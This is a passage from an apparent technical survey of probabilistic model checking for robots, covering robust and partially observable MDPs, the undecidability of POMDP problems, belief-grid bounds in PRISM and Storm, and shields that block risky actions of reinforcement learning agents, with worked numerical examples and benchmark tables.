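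They tested the method on a simulated vehicle that inspects six mooring chains at a floating wind farm and cleans them with a water jet. Cleaning can fail and carries a small risk of damaging the chain or the vehicle. The vehicle should clean as many chains as possible, but the probability of such damage must stay at or below 5% and the expected energy use must fit the remaining battery charge. Before each cleaning attempt, the vehicle updates its bounds and uses a model checker to assess each plan for which chains to clean.

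At the third chain, all eight plans that included cleaning it met both limits, so the vehicle chose the one that cleaned the most chains. The first attempt failed, which used energy and raised the estimated failure rate, leaving seven acceptable plans. A second failure left five, and the third attempt succeeded. At the first chain, the vehicle had up to 64 plans to check, and each additional chain in the mission would double that number. Almost all the computing time went into model checking rather than updating the bounds.

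These intervals are weaker than the ones from counts. They cover disagreement about the starting beliefs but not sampling error, so they have no confidence level and the true rate may well lie outside them. In the example with three failures in 30 minutes, even the observed rate of 0.1 is outside the interval of 0.064 to 0.0825. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, when the experts' range was too high or too low, the interval moved towards the true rate only as observations accumulated, and slowly if the experts' opinion had a large weight. The 5% limit on damage therefore depends on reasonable starting beliefs. Zhao and colleagues list the difficulty of obtaining these beliefs as a limitation, along with the expertise needed to build the model and the longer computing time for more complex robots.

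### Solvers from 2024 to 2026

Robust value iteration, like ordinary value iteration, can stop too early. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes*, point out that PRISM and the newer tool IntervalMDP.jl both lack a sound stopping rule for interval models. Their own solver has one, based on lower and upper values as in interval iteration. It also handles several other kinds of uncertainty set, and solves models with a million states in under a minute.

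A robust MDP can be turned into an ordinary stochastic game in which nature picks a corner of the permitted set of probabilities, because a worst case always lies at a corner. But there may be far too many corners to list. A construction in *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) has 3,879,876 corners for a single action with 21 possible next states. The solver by Meggendorfer and colleagues gets much of its speed from searching for the worst corner directly in each round instead of building the game. If the bounds are intervals, it finds that corner by sorting. It was several orders of magnitude faster than tools that list the corners.

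The fastest version of their method assumes that the engineer knows which transitions are possible, even if their probabilities are uncertain. Bahmani and colleagues show why this matters for requirements without a deadline. Suppose a robot tries an automatic door every minute until it opens. If the door opens with a probability between 0.001 and 0.1 on each try, the robot eventually gets through with probability 1. If the lower bound is 0, the door might never open, so the guaranteed probability of getting through is 0. A lower bound estimated from data can be 0 even when the door has been seen to open. If it opened in 5 of 100 tries, Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower bound below zero, which becomes 0, while the exact interval gives 0.016.

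Bahmani and colleagues proved that if every possible transition has a lower bound above 0, the automata that work for ordinary MDPs also work for interval MDPs, for every requirement in linear temporal logic. Otherwise the problem becomes a game against nature, which needs a more restrictive kind of automaton and slower algorithms. They also derived guarantees for interval models learned from samples.

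Researchers have also recently tried to recover the precision lost by using independent bounds. Parker describes a model of aircraft collision avoidance in which the same two unknowns, the navigation error and how the pilot responds to advice, affect many transitions. A 2025 method learns such models from data when the unknowns also vary from one flight to the next, and bounds the risk that the policy performs worse than guaranteed on a new flight. A 2026 method models the aircraft and the pilot as separate components, each with its own uncertainty. Multiplying their uncertain probabilities produces nonconvex sets that are hard to search, so the method replaces them with simpler approximations.

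A robust policy normally fixes one action for each state, which leaves no room for other preferences. Huynh, Parker and Feng (2025), in *Optimization-Based Robust Permissive Synthesis for Interval MDPs*, instead compute the largest set of actions that is safe under all permitted probabilities, so an operator or learning system can choose freely among them. In their example, a robot must reach its goal with probability at least 0.65. It can take a fast action that succeeds with probability 0.78 or a more careful one that it has to complete twice. If each probability may be off by 0.1, only the fast action is allowed, because the careful one is exposed to the error at both steps. If the error is at most 0.05, both are allowed. The method worked on models with hundreds of thousands of states.

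## Noisy sensing and hidden states (from 2015)

Every policy described so far chooses an action based on the current state, so the robot must be able to identify that state. Engineers often designed the setup to make this possible. Lahijanian and colleagues put radio tags in the building, and Budd and colleagues defined the underwater vehicle's location by which sensors replied. Many systems can't be designed this way, because sensors give wrong readings and some facts are hidden on purpose.

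A partially observable MDP (POMDP) is an MDP in which the policy receives observations instead of states. Several states can give the same observation, and the policy can distinguish them only by using earlier observations and actions. Kwiatkowska and colleagues require such states to have the same available actions, since a missing action would reveal the state. This definition covers a noisy sensor if each state also includes the latest reading.

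Treating a POMDP as an ordinary MDP gives misleading results for both synthesis and verification. Synthesis may return a policy that depends on something the robot can't see, so the robot can't carry it out. Verification results may be wrong because the model gives an attacker information that a real attacker wouldn't have. Bork, Junges and colleagues (2020), in *Verification of indefinite-horizon POMDPs*, give the example of Mastermind, a code-breaking game that is trivial for a player who can see the code.

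### Beliefs

A belief is the probability distribution over hidden states, given everything observed so far. Suppose a doorway is blocked with probability 0.1. The robot's sensor detects a block with probability 0.9 and raises a false alarm with probability 0.2. A "clear" reading can come about in two ways:

- the doorway is blocked and the sensor misses it: 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01
- the doorway is clear and the sensor is right: 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72

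The robot therefore gets a "clear" reading with probability 0.73, and the chance of a block is then 0.01/0.73 = 0.0137. After a "blocked" reading it is 0.09/0.27 = 1/3, so even then the doorway is more likely to be clear. The general rule, for action a and observation o, is:

b′(s′) = P(o | s′) · Σ P(s, a, s′) · b(s) / P(o | b, a)

The sum is over the states s that the robot might have been in, and dividing by the total probability of the observation makes the new belief's probabilities add up to 1.

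Now suppose the robot can either drive through the doorway, which ends in the hazard if the doorway is blocked, or take a detour that reaches the goal with probability 0.95. Driving through is better after a "clear" reading, when it succeeds with probability 0.9863, and the detour is better after a "blocked" reading. With this policy, the robot reaches the goal with probability 0.73 × 0.9863 + 0.27 × 0.95 = 0.9765. Without the sensor it would always take the detour and achieve 0.95, and with a perfect sensor it would achieve 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.995.

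The belief contains everything in the history that matters for the next decision. A POMDP is therefore equivalent to an ordinary MDP whose states are beliefs, called the belief MDP, and the equations from the earlier sections apply to it. However, the belief MDP can have infinitely many states even when the POMDP has only two hidden states. If the robot can take further readings with independent errors, each "clear" reading divides the odds of a block by 8, and each "blocked" reading multiplies them by 4.5. Divisions by 8 never exactly cancel multiplications by 4.5, so each new combination of readings produces a new belief.

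### What no algorithm can decide

Madani, Hanks and Condon proved that no algorithm can decide, for every POMDP and every threshold p, whether some policy reaches the goal with probability above p when the number of steps is unlimited. They published the proof in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning and Infinite-Horizon Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems* (1999) and a longer journal article (2003). Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) note in *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* that the same holds for staying safe forever and for thresholds on reward discounted by a fixed factor at every step. The theorem rules out a method that stops with the right answer on every POMDP, but many individual POMDPs can still be solved.

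The proof uses a robot with no sensors. All its states look alike, so its policy is a list of actions fixed in advance. For any computer program, one can build such a robot so that, to reach the goal, the list has to record each step of the program's run until it halts. The robot's random moves act as spot checks on the record. If the program halts, a correct record exists and takes the robot to the goal with high probability. If the program never halts, every list that ends with it halting contains an error, and the probability of reaching the goal stays low. An algorithm that solved the POMDP problem would therefore also decide whether any given program halts, which Turing proved impossible in 1936.

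The numbers in the record can be arbitrarily large, so the robot can't count them with finitely many states, but it can compare them by tossing coins as it goes. Suppose the record contains two numbers, n and m, that should be equal. In test A, the robot picks one of them at random and tosses two coins for each unit of it. In test B, it tosses one coin for each unit of both. The probability that every coin lands heads is (4⁻ⁿ + 4⁻ᵐ)/2 in test A and 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺ᵐ⁾ in test B. These probabilities are equal if n = m, and otherwise the one in test A is larger. For n = 3 and m = 4, they are 5/512 and 4/512. If the list repeats the record many times, the difference can be detected reliably. The states must be hidden because a policy that could see the coins could adapt the record to the check in progress.

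### What stays decidable

With a fixed number of steps, the robot can reach only finitely many beliefs, so an algorithm can enumerate them, but their number may grow exponentially with the number of steps. With two actions and two possible observations, there are 4^20, or about 10^12, histories of 20 steps.

If later rewards are discounted, so that they count for less, an algorithm can approximate the best value as closely as desired, though it can't always decide whether that value meets an exact threshold. Bork and colleagues consider discounting inadequate for some safety analyses because it understates the probability of late failures. With a discount factor of 0.95 per step, a crash after 100 steps counts for only about 0.006 as much as an immediate one.

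Some questions about probability 1 are also decidable. Whether a policy can make an event recur forever with probability 1 depends only on which states are possible, not on how likely they are. *Ensuring Logic in the Fog* (Zhou, Gao and Yu, 2026) uses this to make the problem finite, since a POMDP with n states has at most 2ⁿ − 1 sets of possible states. Whether a policy can meet the same requirement with probability above 0 is undecidable.

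One policy has to work for every state in the set. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, the robot can't tell two states apart. It could meet its requirement from either with perfect sensing, but the action needed in one may lead to a dead end from the other, so no policy succeeds with probability 1 under the robot's actual sensing. Probability 1 is also a strict standard. In the doorway example, no number of "clear" readings rules out a block, so driving through never meets that standard.

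For thresholds below 1, a program can find a policy that stays safe with probability strictly above the threshold if one exists, but it may run forever if none does. The program tries all finite-memory policies in turn. This works because Chakraborty and colleagues proved that if any policy exceeds the threshold, so does one with finite memory. They argue that, apart from a set of runs with probability 0, a run stays safe forever only if it eventually reaches a belief from which safety is certain. So if a policy exceeds the threshold, then after some finite number of steps the probability of having reached such a belief is already above the threshold. The policy needs to remember only those steps, and a finite-memory policy can take over afterwards.

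### Bounds from a grid of beliefs

Because the best probability can't be computed exactly in general, the tools compute lower and upper bounds on it. *Verification and Control of Partially Observable Probabilistic Real-Time Systems* (Norman, Parker and Zou, 2015) added such a method to PRISM. The method computes values for a finite grid of beliefs and estimates the rest by interpolation.

In the doorway example, the robot's best probability of success if it has to decide at once is 1 when the doorway is certainly clear and 0.95 when it is certainly blocked. With only these two grid points, the belief after a "clear" reading gets the value 0.9863 × 1 + 0.0137 × 0.95 = 0.9993, although the correct value is 0.9863. The estimate is too high because interpolation amounts to telling the robot which grid point applies, and extra information can't make the best policy worse. The result is therefore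 always an upper bound:

| Grid points (chance of a block) | Upper bound on reaching the goal |
|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.995 |
| 0, 0.1 and 1 | 0.9815 |
| 0, 0.05 and 1 | 0.9765 (exact) |

The coarsest grid gives the same value as a perfect sensor. Adding a point at 0.05 eliminates the error, because that is the belief at which the robot should switch from driving through to taking the detour.

To find the lower bound, PRISM uses the computed values to construct a finite-memory policy, combines it with the POMDP to get a Markov chain, and solves that chain. The result is a lower bound because the best policy must do at least as well. If the requirement lies between the two bounds, the engineer can refine the grid and try again. The bounds converge as the grid gets finer, but nobody can say in advance how fine it has to be.

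For synthesis, the lower bound is the guarantee, because it comes with a policy that achieves it. For security, the upper bound matters, since it limits what any attacker can do. Norman and colleagues analysed a device that passes messages between low-security and high-security computers. A high-security computer can try to leak a secret bit by varying the delay before its acknowledgements, and the device adds random delays to hide this. They also analysed a protocol in which the sender secretly picks a number from 1 to 8, and a dishonest recipient gains an advantage by guessing it:

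| Model | States | Most states that look alike | Grid points | Seconds | Attacker's best probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device, 2 messages | 243 | 3 | 342 | 0.7 | 0.940 to 0.992 |
| Device, 2 messages | 243 | 3 | 4,845 | 4.0 | 0.940 to 0.941 |
| Device, 8 messages, with a deadline | 59,287 | 3 | 86,832 | 285 | 0.531 to 0.532 |
| Protocol | 1,273 | 9 | 23,435 | 4.8 | 0.125 to 0.375 |
| Protocol | 1,273 | 9 | 318,312 | 305 | 0.125 to 0.237 |

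An ordinary MDP analysis gives 1.0 in every row, because an attacker who sees the secret always succeeds. The number of states that look alike affects precision more than the total number of states. With three such states, a grid that divides each probability into 40 steps needs 861 points per observation. With nine, a coarser grid of 8 steps needs 12,870. The true answer for the protocol is 1/8, but an engineer who needed to show that the risk was below 0.2 couldn't have done so with either grid.

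### Exploring beliefs in Storm

Bork and colleagues developed a method for Storm that builds the belief MDP step by step from the initial belief, stops where further exploration seems unlikely to change the result, and substitutes a bound for the unexplored part. The upper bound is the probability that a robot with perfect sensing would succeed from the cut-off point. Treating the unexplored part as a failure gives a lower bound, and the value of any known policy gives a better one.

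Cut-offs alone may not help much, because a robot with perfect sensing may succeed from almost anywhere. Storm therefore combines them with a grid and refines both in rounds. If only finitely many beliefs are reachable, it can explore them all and get the exact answer. It did so in under a second on a 125-state version of the protocol above, where PRISM's finer grid took 23 seconds and left a range of 0.13 to 0.22. Storm's best bounds on five planning problems with infinitely many beliefs were:

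| Model | States | Observations | Lower bound | Upper bound | With perfect sensing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 17 | 4 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 1 |
| Refuelling, small | 208 | 50 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Refuelling, large | 470 | 66 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| Drone, fewer observations | 1,226 | 384 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Drone, more observations | 1,226 | 761 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

On the 17-state grid, PRISM could only bound the probability between 0.21 and 1. Storm also left a gap of 0.13 on a model with 470 states. Such gaps make designs harder to compare. The second drone can distinguish more situations than the first, and its guaranteed probability is 0.12 higher. But the first drone's true probability could be anywhere from 0.84 to 0.96, so the better sensors may account for most of this difference or almost none of it.

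Hidden information doesn't always reduce what a policy can achieve. Volk and colleagues analysed a version of the orchard game in which players see which types of fruit are left but not how many pieces. The model has 546 observations, and the lower and upper bounds on the best probability of winning are both 0.63135, the same as with full information, because players can count the fruit they pick. If someone secretly steals fruit before the game starts, counting is no longer enough. The best probability is then 0.65986, compared with 0.66574 for players who can see how many pieces are left.

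*Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues, 2024) compared the tools PRISM, Storm and PAYNT on only three POMDP benchmarks. It described tool support for POMDPs and other advanced models as still at an early stage.

### Small policies with memory

PAYNT searches directly for a policy with a small memory instead of computing beliefs. Such a policy is a machine with a few internal nodes, in which the current node and observation determine the action and the next node. Combining a policy of k nodes with a POMDP of n states yields a Markov chain of at most k × n states, which a model checker can solve efficiently. The resulting probability is a lower bound on the best achievable one, but this method gives no upper bound.

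A little memory can make a large difference. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe a robot that can't distinguish two cells of a grid. If it always moves the same way in both, its probability of reaching the goal without entering the hazard is 0. If it moves east twice and then south, it is probably in the right cell when it turns and has a real chance of success. But Zhou and colleagues point out that the amount of memory needed is undecidable. If a search with four nodes reaches 0.9 and the requirement is 0.95, the engineer can't tell whether to allow a fifth node or buy a better sensor. An upper bound of 0.94 from one of the other methods would show that more memory can't meet the requirement, so the engineer would need the better sensor.

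The number of possible machines grows rapidly with the number of nodes, so Chakraborty and colleagues use a planner to guide the search. The planner simulates possible futures and suggests an action for any history, but its suggestions come with no guarantees. A learning algorithm generalises from these suggestions to a small machine, which Storm then checks. If the machine fails the check, Storm returns a set of unsafe runs, and the algorithm looks for a point where the machine departed from the planner's suggestions.

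The example is a robot on a grid four cells wide that sees only the colour of its cell. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9; otherwise the robot stays where it is. The robot must stay safe forever with probability above 0.7. The first machine always moves right, which takes the robot off the grid within four moves with probability 0.9⁴ = 0.656. After one correction, the algorithm finds a machine with four nodes that moves right three times and then goes up and down between two safe cells. This machine succeeds if the first three moves all succeed, which has probability 0.9³ = 0.729.

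As with rules written by language models, the guarantee depends on the final check, not on the source of the policy. The search is certain to end only if the planner's advice amounts to a finite-memory policy that meets the requirement by some margin. Otherwise, it may stop without finding a policy or run forever.

Zhou and colleagues also rely on a planner, but base its rewards on proven success. They first compute sets of states for which a single policy succeeds with probability 1 from every state in the set. If a belief puts probability 0.8 on such a set, the robot can follow that policy and succeed with probability at least 0.8. The planner looks for actions that lead to beliefs with a high guaranteed probability of success, and the robot can switch to the proven policy when it reaches one. This also gives a lower bound on the probability of success, and it works for tasks that never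 end, such as repeatedly visiting two places.

### Uncertain probabilities and hidden states together

All these methods assume the sensor's error rates are known exactly, but exact rates are hard to establish for a neural network that reads camera images. A robust POMDP allows a set of possible values instead. Suppose the doorway sensor detects a block with a probability between 0.8 and 0.95. After a "clear" reading, the chance of a block is between 0.0069 and 0.027, so the robot has a range of beliefs instead of one. If it follows the same policy, its guaranteed probability of reaching the goal falls from 0.9765 to 0.967.

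For robust MDPs with independent bounds, it makes no difference whether the unknown probabilities are fixed or can change. *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2024) proves that it can make a difference when states are hidden. In the paper's example, the best guaranteed reward is 66⅔ if the probabilities are fixed and 65½ if they can change. A policy for a POMDP usually needs memory, and the worst case can then be worse if the probabilities can change depending on what has happened so far.

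Whether to assume fixed or changing probabilities depends on the source of the uncertainty. Bovy and colleagues describe a delivery drone with a dented blade, which makes it drift with an unknown but fixed probability. Wind also makes it drift, but with a probability that changes over time. In a third case, a city tries several positions for the monitors that detect drones in no-fly zones before settling on one arrangement, so the probability of detection changes at first and then stays fixed. A guarantee that holds for changing probabilities also holds for fixed ones, but its bound is lower.

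As in robust MDPs, the order of choices matters. In another of their examples, the guaranteed reward falls from 150 to 30 if nature sees the robot's action before choosing. Bovy and colleagues proved that an optimal policy exists for any fixed number of steps, but left the question open for discounted rewards without a step limit. They also found that earlier algorithms for robust POMDPs make different assumptions about nature, so two correct programs can return different guarantees for what looks like the same model.

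## Shields for learning agents (from 2018)

The methods described so far determine the policy before the robot starts work. In reinforcement learning, an agent instead improves its policy by trial and error, gradually shifting towards actions that led to higher rewards. An agent that knows nothing about a hazard may have to enter it many times before it learns to stay away. This does no harm in a simulator but could wreck a real robot. A large penalty helps only after the agent has received it, and even then it does not bound the risk.

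A shield checks each action before the agent takes it and blocks it if the risk is too high. Engineers compute the shield from a model that only needs to cover what matters for safety. The agent can learn the rest, such as which route is fastest. The safety guarantee doesn't depend on how the learning algorithm works.

### Ruling out every violation

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) built the first shields for reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, which they presented at a conference in 2018. Their models list the possible outcomes of each action without assigning probabilities, and the algorithm treats the environment as an opponent that can choose any of these outcomes.

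The algorithm combines the model with an automaton for the safety requirement and marks as lost every state that violates the requirement. It then marks every state in which each available action could lead to a lost state, and repeats this until it finds no more. The shield allows an action only if it cannot lead to a lost state.

In one example, an agent learns to run a hot-water tank using little energy. The tank holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. The open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and up to 1 litre per second flows out. The valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. If the agent opens it at 94 litres, 6 more litres may flow in before the agent can close it. The shield therefore never lets the agent open the valve when the tank contains more than 93 litres.

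A shield can give the agent a list of allowed actions to choose from, or replace a forbidden action after the agent has chosen it. If the shield replaces forbidden actions, the agent may never learn to avoid them, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on the water tank, robots in two grid worlds, a simulated car, and the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out. Computing the shields for the tank, grid worlds and car took about two seconds or less. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. Shielded agents learned faster in the car and tank tests. In Seaquest, the shield prevented violations without changing the score.

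This kind of shield doesn't work for the delivery robot. Both routes from the junction can end in the hazard, so the junction is a lost state and the shield has no action to allow.

### Allowing some risk

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) used an MDP instead, so that a shield could accept small risks. For each action, a model checker computes the probability that the robot enters the hazard if it takes this action now and acts as safely as possible afterwards. The shield compares this risk with a threshold.

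With a fixed threshold of 0.05, the shield's decision at the junction depends on how much the engineers know about h, the risk in the side corridor:

| Knowledge of h | Risk of "short" | Risk of "long" | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.0385 | long |
| 20 hazards in 1,000 trips | 0.1 | up to 0.058 | neither |
| 200 hazards in 10,000 trips | 0.1 | up to 0.044 | long |

The last two rows use the upper end of the 95% interval for h, which is 0.031 after 1,000 trips and 0.023 after 10,000. After 1,000 trips the shield blocks both routes, although the long one is actually safe enough. The robot then can't make the other 9,000 trips, so the shield needs a rule for when no route passes.

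Jansen and colleagues avoided this problem by setting the threshold relative to the safest action. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) describes their shield as blocking any action whose risk is more than a chosen multiple of the lowest available risk. The safest action always passes, however dangerous it is. With a multiple of two and the exact value of h, the limit for the robot is 0.077, so the shield blocks the short route. If engineers applied the same multiple to the worst-case risks after 1,000 trips, the limit would be about 0.12 and the short route would pass, so poorer data would make the shield more lenient. If the lowest available risk is 0, any multiple of it is also 0, so the shield allows only actions with no risk.

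### Small risks add up

Neither kind of threshold bounds the risk of a whole run. Suppose the robot makes 100 decisions, and each time it can take a shortcut that ends in the hazard with probability 0.01. If it gets through a shortcut safely, it can avoid all further risk by never taking another. The lowest achievable risk after choosing a shortcut is therefore always 0.01, and a shield with a threshold of 0.01 allows every shortcut. A robot that always takes the shortcut enters the hazard with probability 1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63. The shield's risk calculation assumes that the robot will act as safely as possible from the next step on, but the shield does not force it to.

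The simplest solution is to make the limits so small that their sum is acceptable. If each of 100 decisions adds at most 0.0005 to the risk, the risk of the whole run is at most 0.05. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) applies this idea to robots with unknown continuous motion. The shield learns a statistical model of the motion and uses it to predict whether a backup controller, supplied by the engineer, could still return the robot to a safe region after the next action. If a return isn't likely enough, the backup controller takes over immediately.

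One test used Hopper, a simulated hopping robot. Limiting the risk at each of 1,000 steps to 0.0001 bounds the risk of the whole run at 0.1. The robot never fell in the final tests, but the backup controller took over at every step, so the robot never used what it had learned. The bound requires an accurate motion model, and some agents violated their safety requirements early in training, before the model was accurate.

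### A risk budget for the whole run

Giving every step the same risk limit wastes much of the permitted risk, because most steps don't need their share. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) instead gives the agent a risk budget for the whole run. Before each step, the agent chooses an action and assigns a budget to every possible next state. It must assign 1 to the hazard and, to any other state, at least the lowest risk achievable from there. The average of these budgets, weighted by each state's probability, can't exceed the current budget.

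Suppose the delivery robot starts at the junction with a budget of 0.05. The short route needs 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, which is too much, so the robot takes the long one and enters the side corridor with its budget of 0.05. There, the possible hazard uses up 0.02 × 1 = 0.02, and the goal needs nothing. This leaves 0.03 for the case where the robot returns to the junction. Since that happens with probability 0.48, the robot can have a budget of 0.03/0.48 = 0.0625 when it gets there:

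| Times the robot has returned | Budget at the junction | "Short" allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | no |
| 1 | 0.0625 | no |
| 2 | 0.089 | no |
| 3 | 0.143 | yes |

The robot can therefore take the long route up to three times and then switch to the short one. This policy has a total risk of 0.045, yet a shield with a threshold of 0.05 for each decision would block the short route on every visit. The budget method is also stricter when small risks add up. In the example with 100 shortcuts, a budget of 0.05 allows only five.

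Requiring the agent to assign budgets in advance also avoids an impossibility result. Heck and colleagues proved that a shield with information about only the current run can't enforce a limit on total risk without interfering with some safe policies. Suppose a coin toss sends the robot into one of two rooms. Each room has a safe action and a reckless one that always ends in the hazard, and the permitted risk is 0.5. A policy that takes the reckless action in only one room is acceptable, but one that takes it in both has a risk of 1. When the robot chooses the reckless action in one room, the shield has no information about what it would have done in the other. Blocking the action may interfere with an acceptable policy, while allowing it in both rooms permits an unacceptable one. With budgets, the robot must assign each room a budget before the toss, for example 1 to the left room and 0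 to the right.

Heck and colleagues' shields start by allowing only the safest actions, then go through a log of the agent's past choices in order. A shield adds each choice to the allowed set if even the riskiest policy it would then permit stays within the risk limit. Choices added early can use up risk that later, more useful ones would need. The shield can also learn from new runs, but only after each run ends, because updates during a run can let unsafe policies through.

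They compared these shields with two others on models with known probabilities. One allows only the safest actions, and the other allows any action whose risk is within a fixed margin of the lowest. The agents in this table pursue reward and ignore safety. Each cell gives the risk of a run, followed by the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed:

| Model | Limit on risk | No shield | Safest actions only | Margin for each decision | Built from a log |
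|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery corridor | 0.1 | 0.125 | 0, 2% | 0, 2% | 0.100, 20% |
| Power management | 0.05 | 0.479 | 0, 77% | 0.479, 100% | 0.050, 85% |
| Delivery drone, small | 0.2 | 0.240 | 0, 21% | 0.240, 100% | 0.200, 66% |
| Delivery drone, large | 0.2 | 0.912 | 0, 16% | 0.139, 92% | 0.200, 74% |

The fixed margin often blocked either as much as the strictest shield or nothing at all. It worked well on the large drone model, but an engineer couldn't have relied on this, because the margin doesn't guarantee any limit on the run. The shields built from logs always stayed within the limit. They can also run in real time. Even the slowest version, which updates itself between runs, handled about 700 decisions per second. Heck and colleagues measured how many choices the shields allowed but not how much reward the agents earned, so the effect of blocking actions on reward is unknown.

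### Learning the probabilities first

Three methods from 2026 compute shields from interval MDPs learned from data, so they don't need known probabilities. All three assume that the agent observes its state correctly, and they differ mainly in how the agent can get data.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues assume a simulator in which they can try every action in every state, up to 20,000 times each. They also need to know which transitions are possible or the smallest probability any transition can have. Their shield applies the budget rule with the worst probabilities in the intervals. With 95% confidence, the limit on the risk of a run then holds in the true environment during and after training.

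They tested this robust shielding on two versions each of a media-streaming problem, a grid world with bombs, and Pac-Man, and compared it with shields that treat observed frequencies as exact probabilities. With small and medium samples, the shields based on observed frequencies often failed to keep the agent as safe as required, though the agent often earned high rewards. The robust shields met the requirement whenever there was enough data to build one. With small samples in a slippery version of Pac-Man, no policy was safe enough in the worst case, as with the delivery robot after 1,000 trips. Agents with robust shields earned less when data was scarce, but as the samples grew, their rewards came close to those possible with known probabilities. Each safety figure is based on 15 test episodes in each of three training runs, which is too few to distinguish a risk of 1% from one of 5%,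 so the guarantee is supported more by the proof than by these tests.

In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) assume no such simulator. The agent knows which transitions are possible and collects all its data while it works, so accidents during data collection count. After every 1,000 episodes, the system updates the intervals and computes a new shield. The shield allows an action if its worst-case risk over the next 100 steps is at most 0.05. If no action meets that limit, the shield allows every action whose worst-case risk is within 0.01 of the safest action's. After its 1,000 trips, the delivery robot could therefore still take the long route and collect more data.

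A strict shield can keep an agent ignorant, because it blocks little-known actions along with dangerous ones. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore the shield and act at random in 5% of steps. When they made the random actions obey the shield too, agents in two environments missed better routes. The price is that the shield doesn't bound the risk during training. With the standard settings, the final policies had these averages over 100 training runs:

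| Environment | Reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 14.89 | 8.3% |
| Ant passing a predator | 5.27 | 4.5% |
| Field of sinkholes | 57.05 | 3.6% |
| Choice between two roads | 5.12 | 0.0% |
| Checkpoints near a gravity well | 8.27 | 3.9% |

In the aircraft test, the estimates improved slowly and the shield mostly used its fallback rule for when no action passes, which explains how the risk could exceed 5%. Near the gravity well, an agent without a shield earned 30.35 but had an accident in 99.2% of episodes. With a shield computed from the true probabilities, the agent earned 19.86 and 4.5% of episodes were unsafe. The agent with the learned shield earned less than half as much because it had to learn the probabilities.

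The number of steps the shield looks ahead also matters. The two roads are each 100 steps long, and the agent has an accident in 40.1% of episodes on the more rewarding one. A shield that looked ahead 75 steps or fewer let the agent take this road, while one that looked ahead 100 steps blocked it. The standard settings also estimate intervals with a method that gives no confidence level. Brorholt and colleagues tried intervals with a confidence level too, but these sometimes stayed too wide to be useful.

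Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent that can learn only from a fixed set of past runs. They assume that the engineer knows the possible transitions, the unsafe states and the target states. The agent starts from the policy that produced the data and changes it only where there is enough data to support a change. Earlier methods of this kind assume that the old policy is safe, but here the shield corrects it too.

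The experiments, each repeated 1,000 times, used random MDPs, a boat near a waterfall, a frozen lake with holes, and a Pac-Man maze with 118,000 states. When data was scarce, shielded agents usually earned more reward than unshielded ones, because accidents also reduced the reward in these tests. In Pac-Man, the ten worst shielded runs had a better average than all the unshielded runs, whatever the size of the data set. On the frozen lake, agents with little data avoided the holes but didn't reach the goal. With plenty of data, the shield made little difference to the reward.

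Galesloot and colleagues inferred safety from the rewards and didn't report how often agents entered unsafe states. Their guarantee holds with 90% confidence and covers single decisions, with a risk threshold of 0.2 in three of the four tests. After each allowed action, some policy can keep the risk from then on within 0.2, but the agent doesn't have to follow it, so the risk over a whole run can be higher.

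## Continuous motion and unknown noise (from 2019)

A drone's position and speed can take infinitely many values, and so can the push it gets from a gust of wind. No table can list a probability for each of them, so the algorithms for finite models have nothing to work on. Engineers describe such motion with equations that compute the next state from the current one. For a drone flying along a straight line, with position p, speed v and a control input u between −4 and 4, Badings, Romao and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Control for Dynamical Systems With Non-Gaussian Noise via Formal Abstractions*, use:

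p′ = p + v + 0.5u + noise

v′ = v + u + noise

There are two main ways to get a guarantee from such equations. One is abstraction, which replaces the equations with a finite model that a model checker can solve. The other is to keep the equations and look for a certificate, a function of the state that proves a bound on the risk.

### Cutting the space into cells

In 2009, Lahijanian and colleagues divided the states of a noisy system into regions. StocHy, a tool from 2019, builds interval MDPs for such systems automatically, but it needs the exact distribution of the noise. Engineers often assume the noise follows a bell curve, which fits turbulence poorly. Badings and colleagues' method needs only samples of the noise, for example from a simulator or past flights. *Sampling-Based Robust Control of Autonomous Systems with Non-Gaussian Noise* (2021) presented a first version of this method.

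The method starts by laying a grid over a bounded part of the state space. Each cell becomes a state of the finite model, and one extra state stands for everything outside the grid and counts as failure. The goal and the obstacles must each consist of whole cells.

Each action aims at a target point, such as the centre of a cell. The model includes an action in a cell only if, without noise, the system could hit the target from every point in that cell. Suppose a robot on a straight track moves by x′ = x + u + noise, with u between −2 and 2, and the cells are 1 m wide. From the cell between 0 and 1, aiming at 1.5 requires a u between 0.5 and 1.5, so the action is available. Aiming at 2.5 would require a u of 2.5 from position 0, so the model excludes this action, even though a robot at 0.8 would need a u of only 1.7. Excluding such moves can make the guarantee lower than necessary, but it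 can't make it too high.

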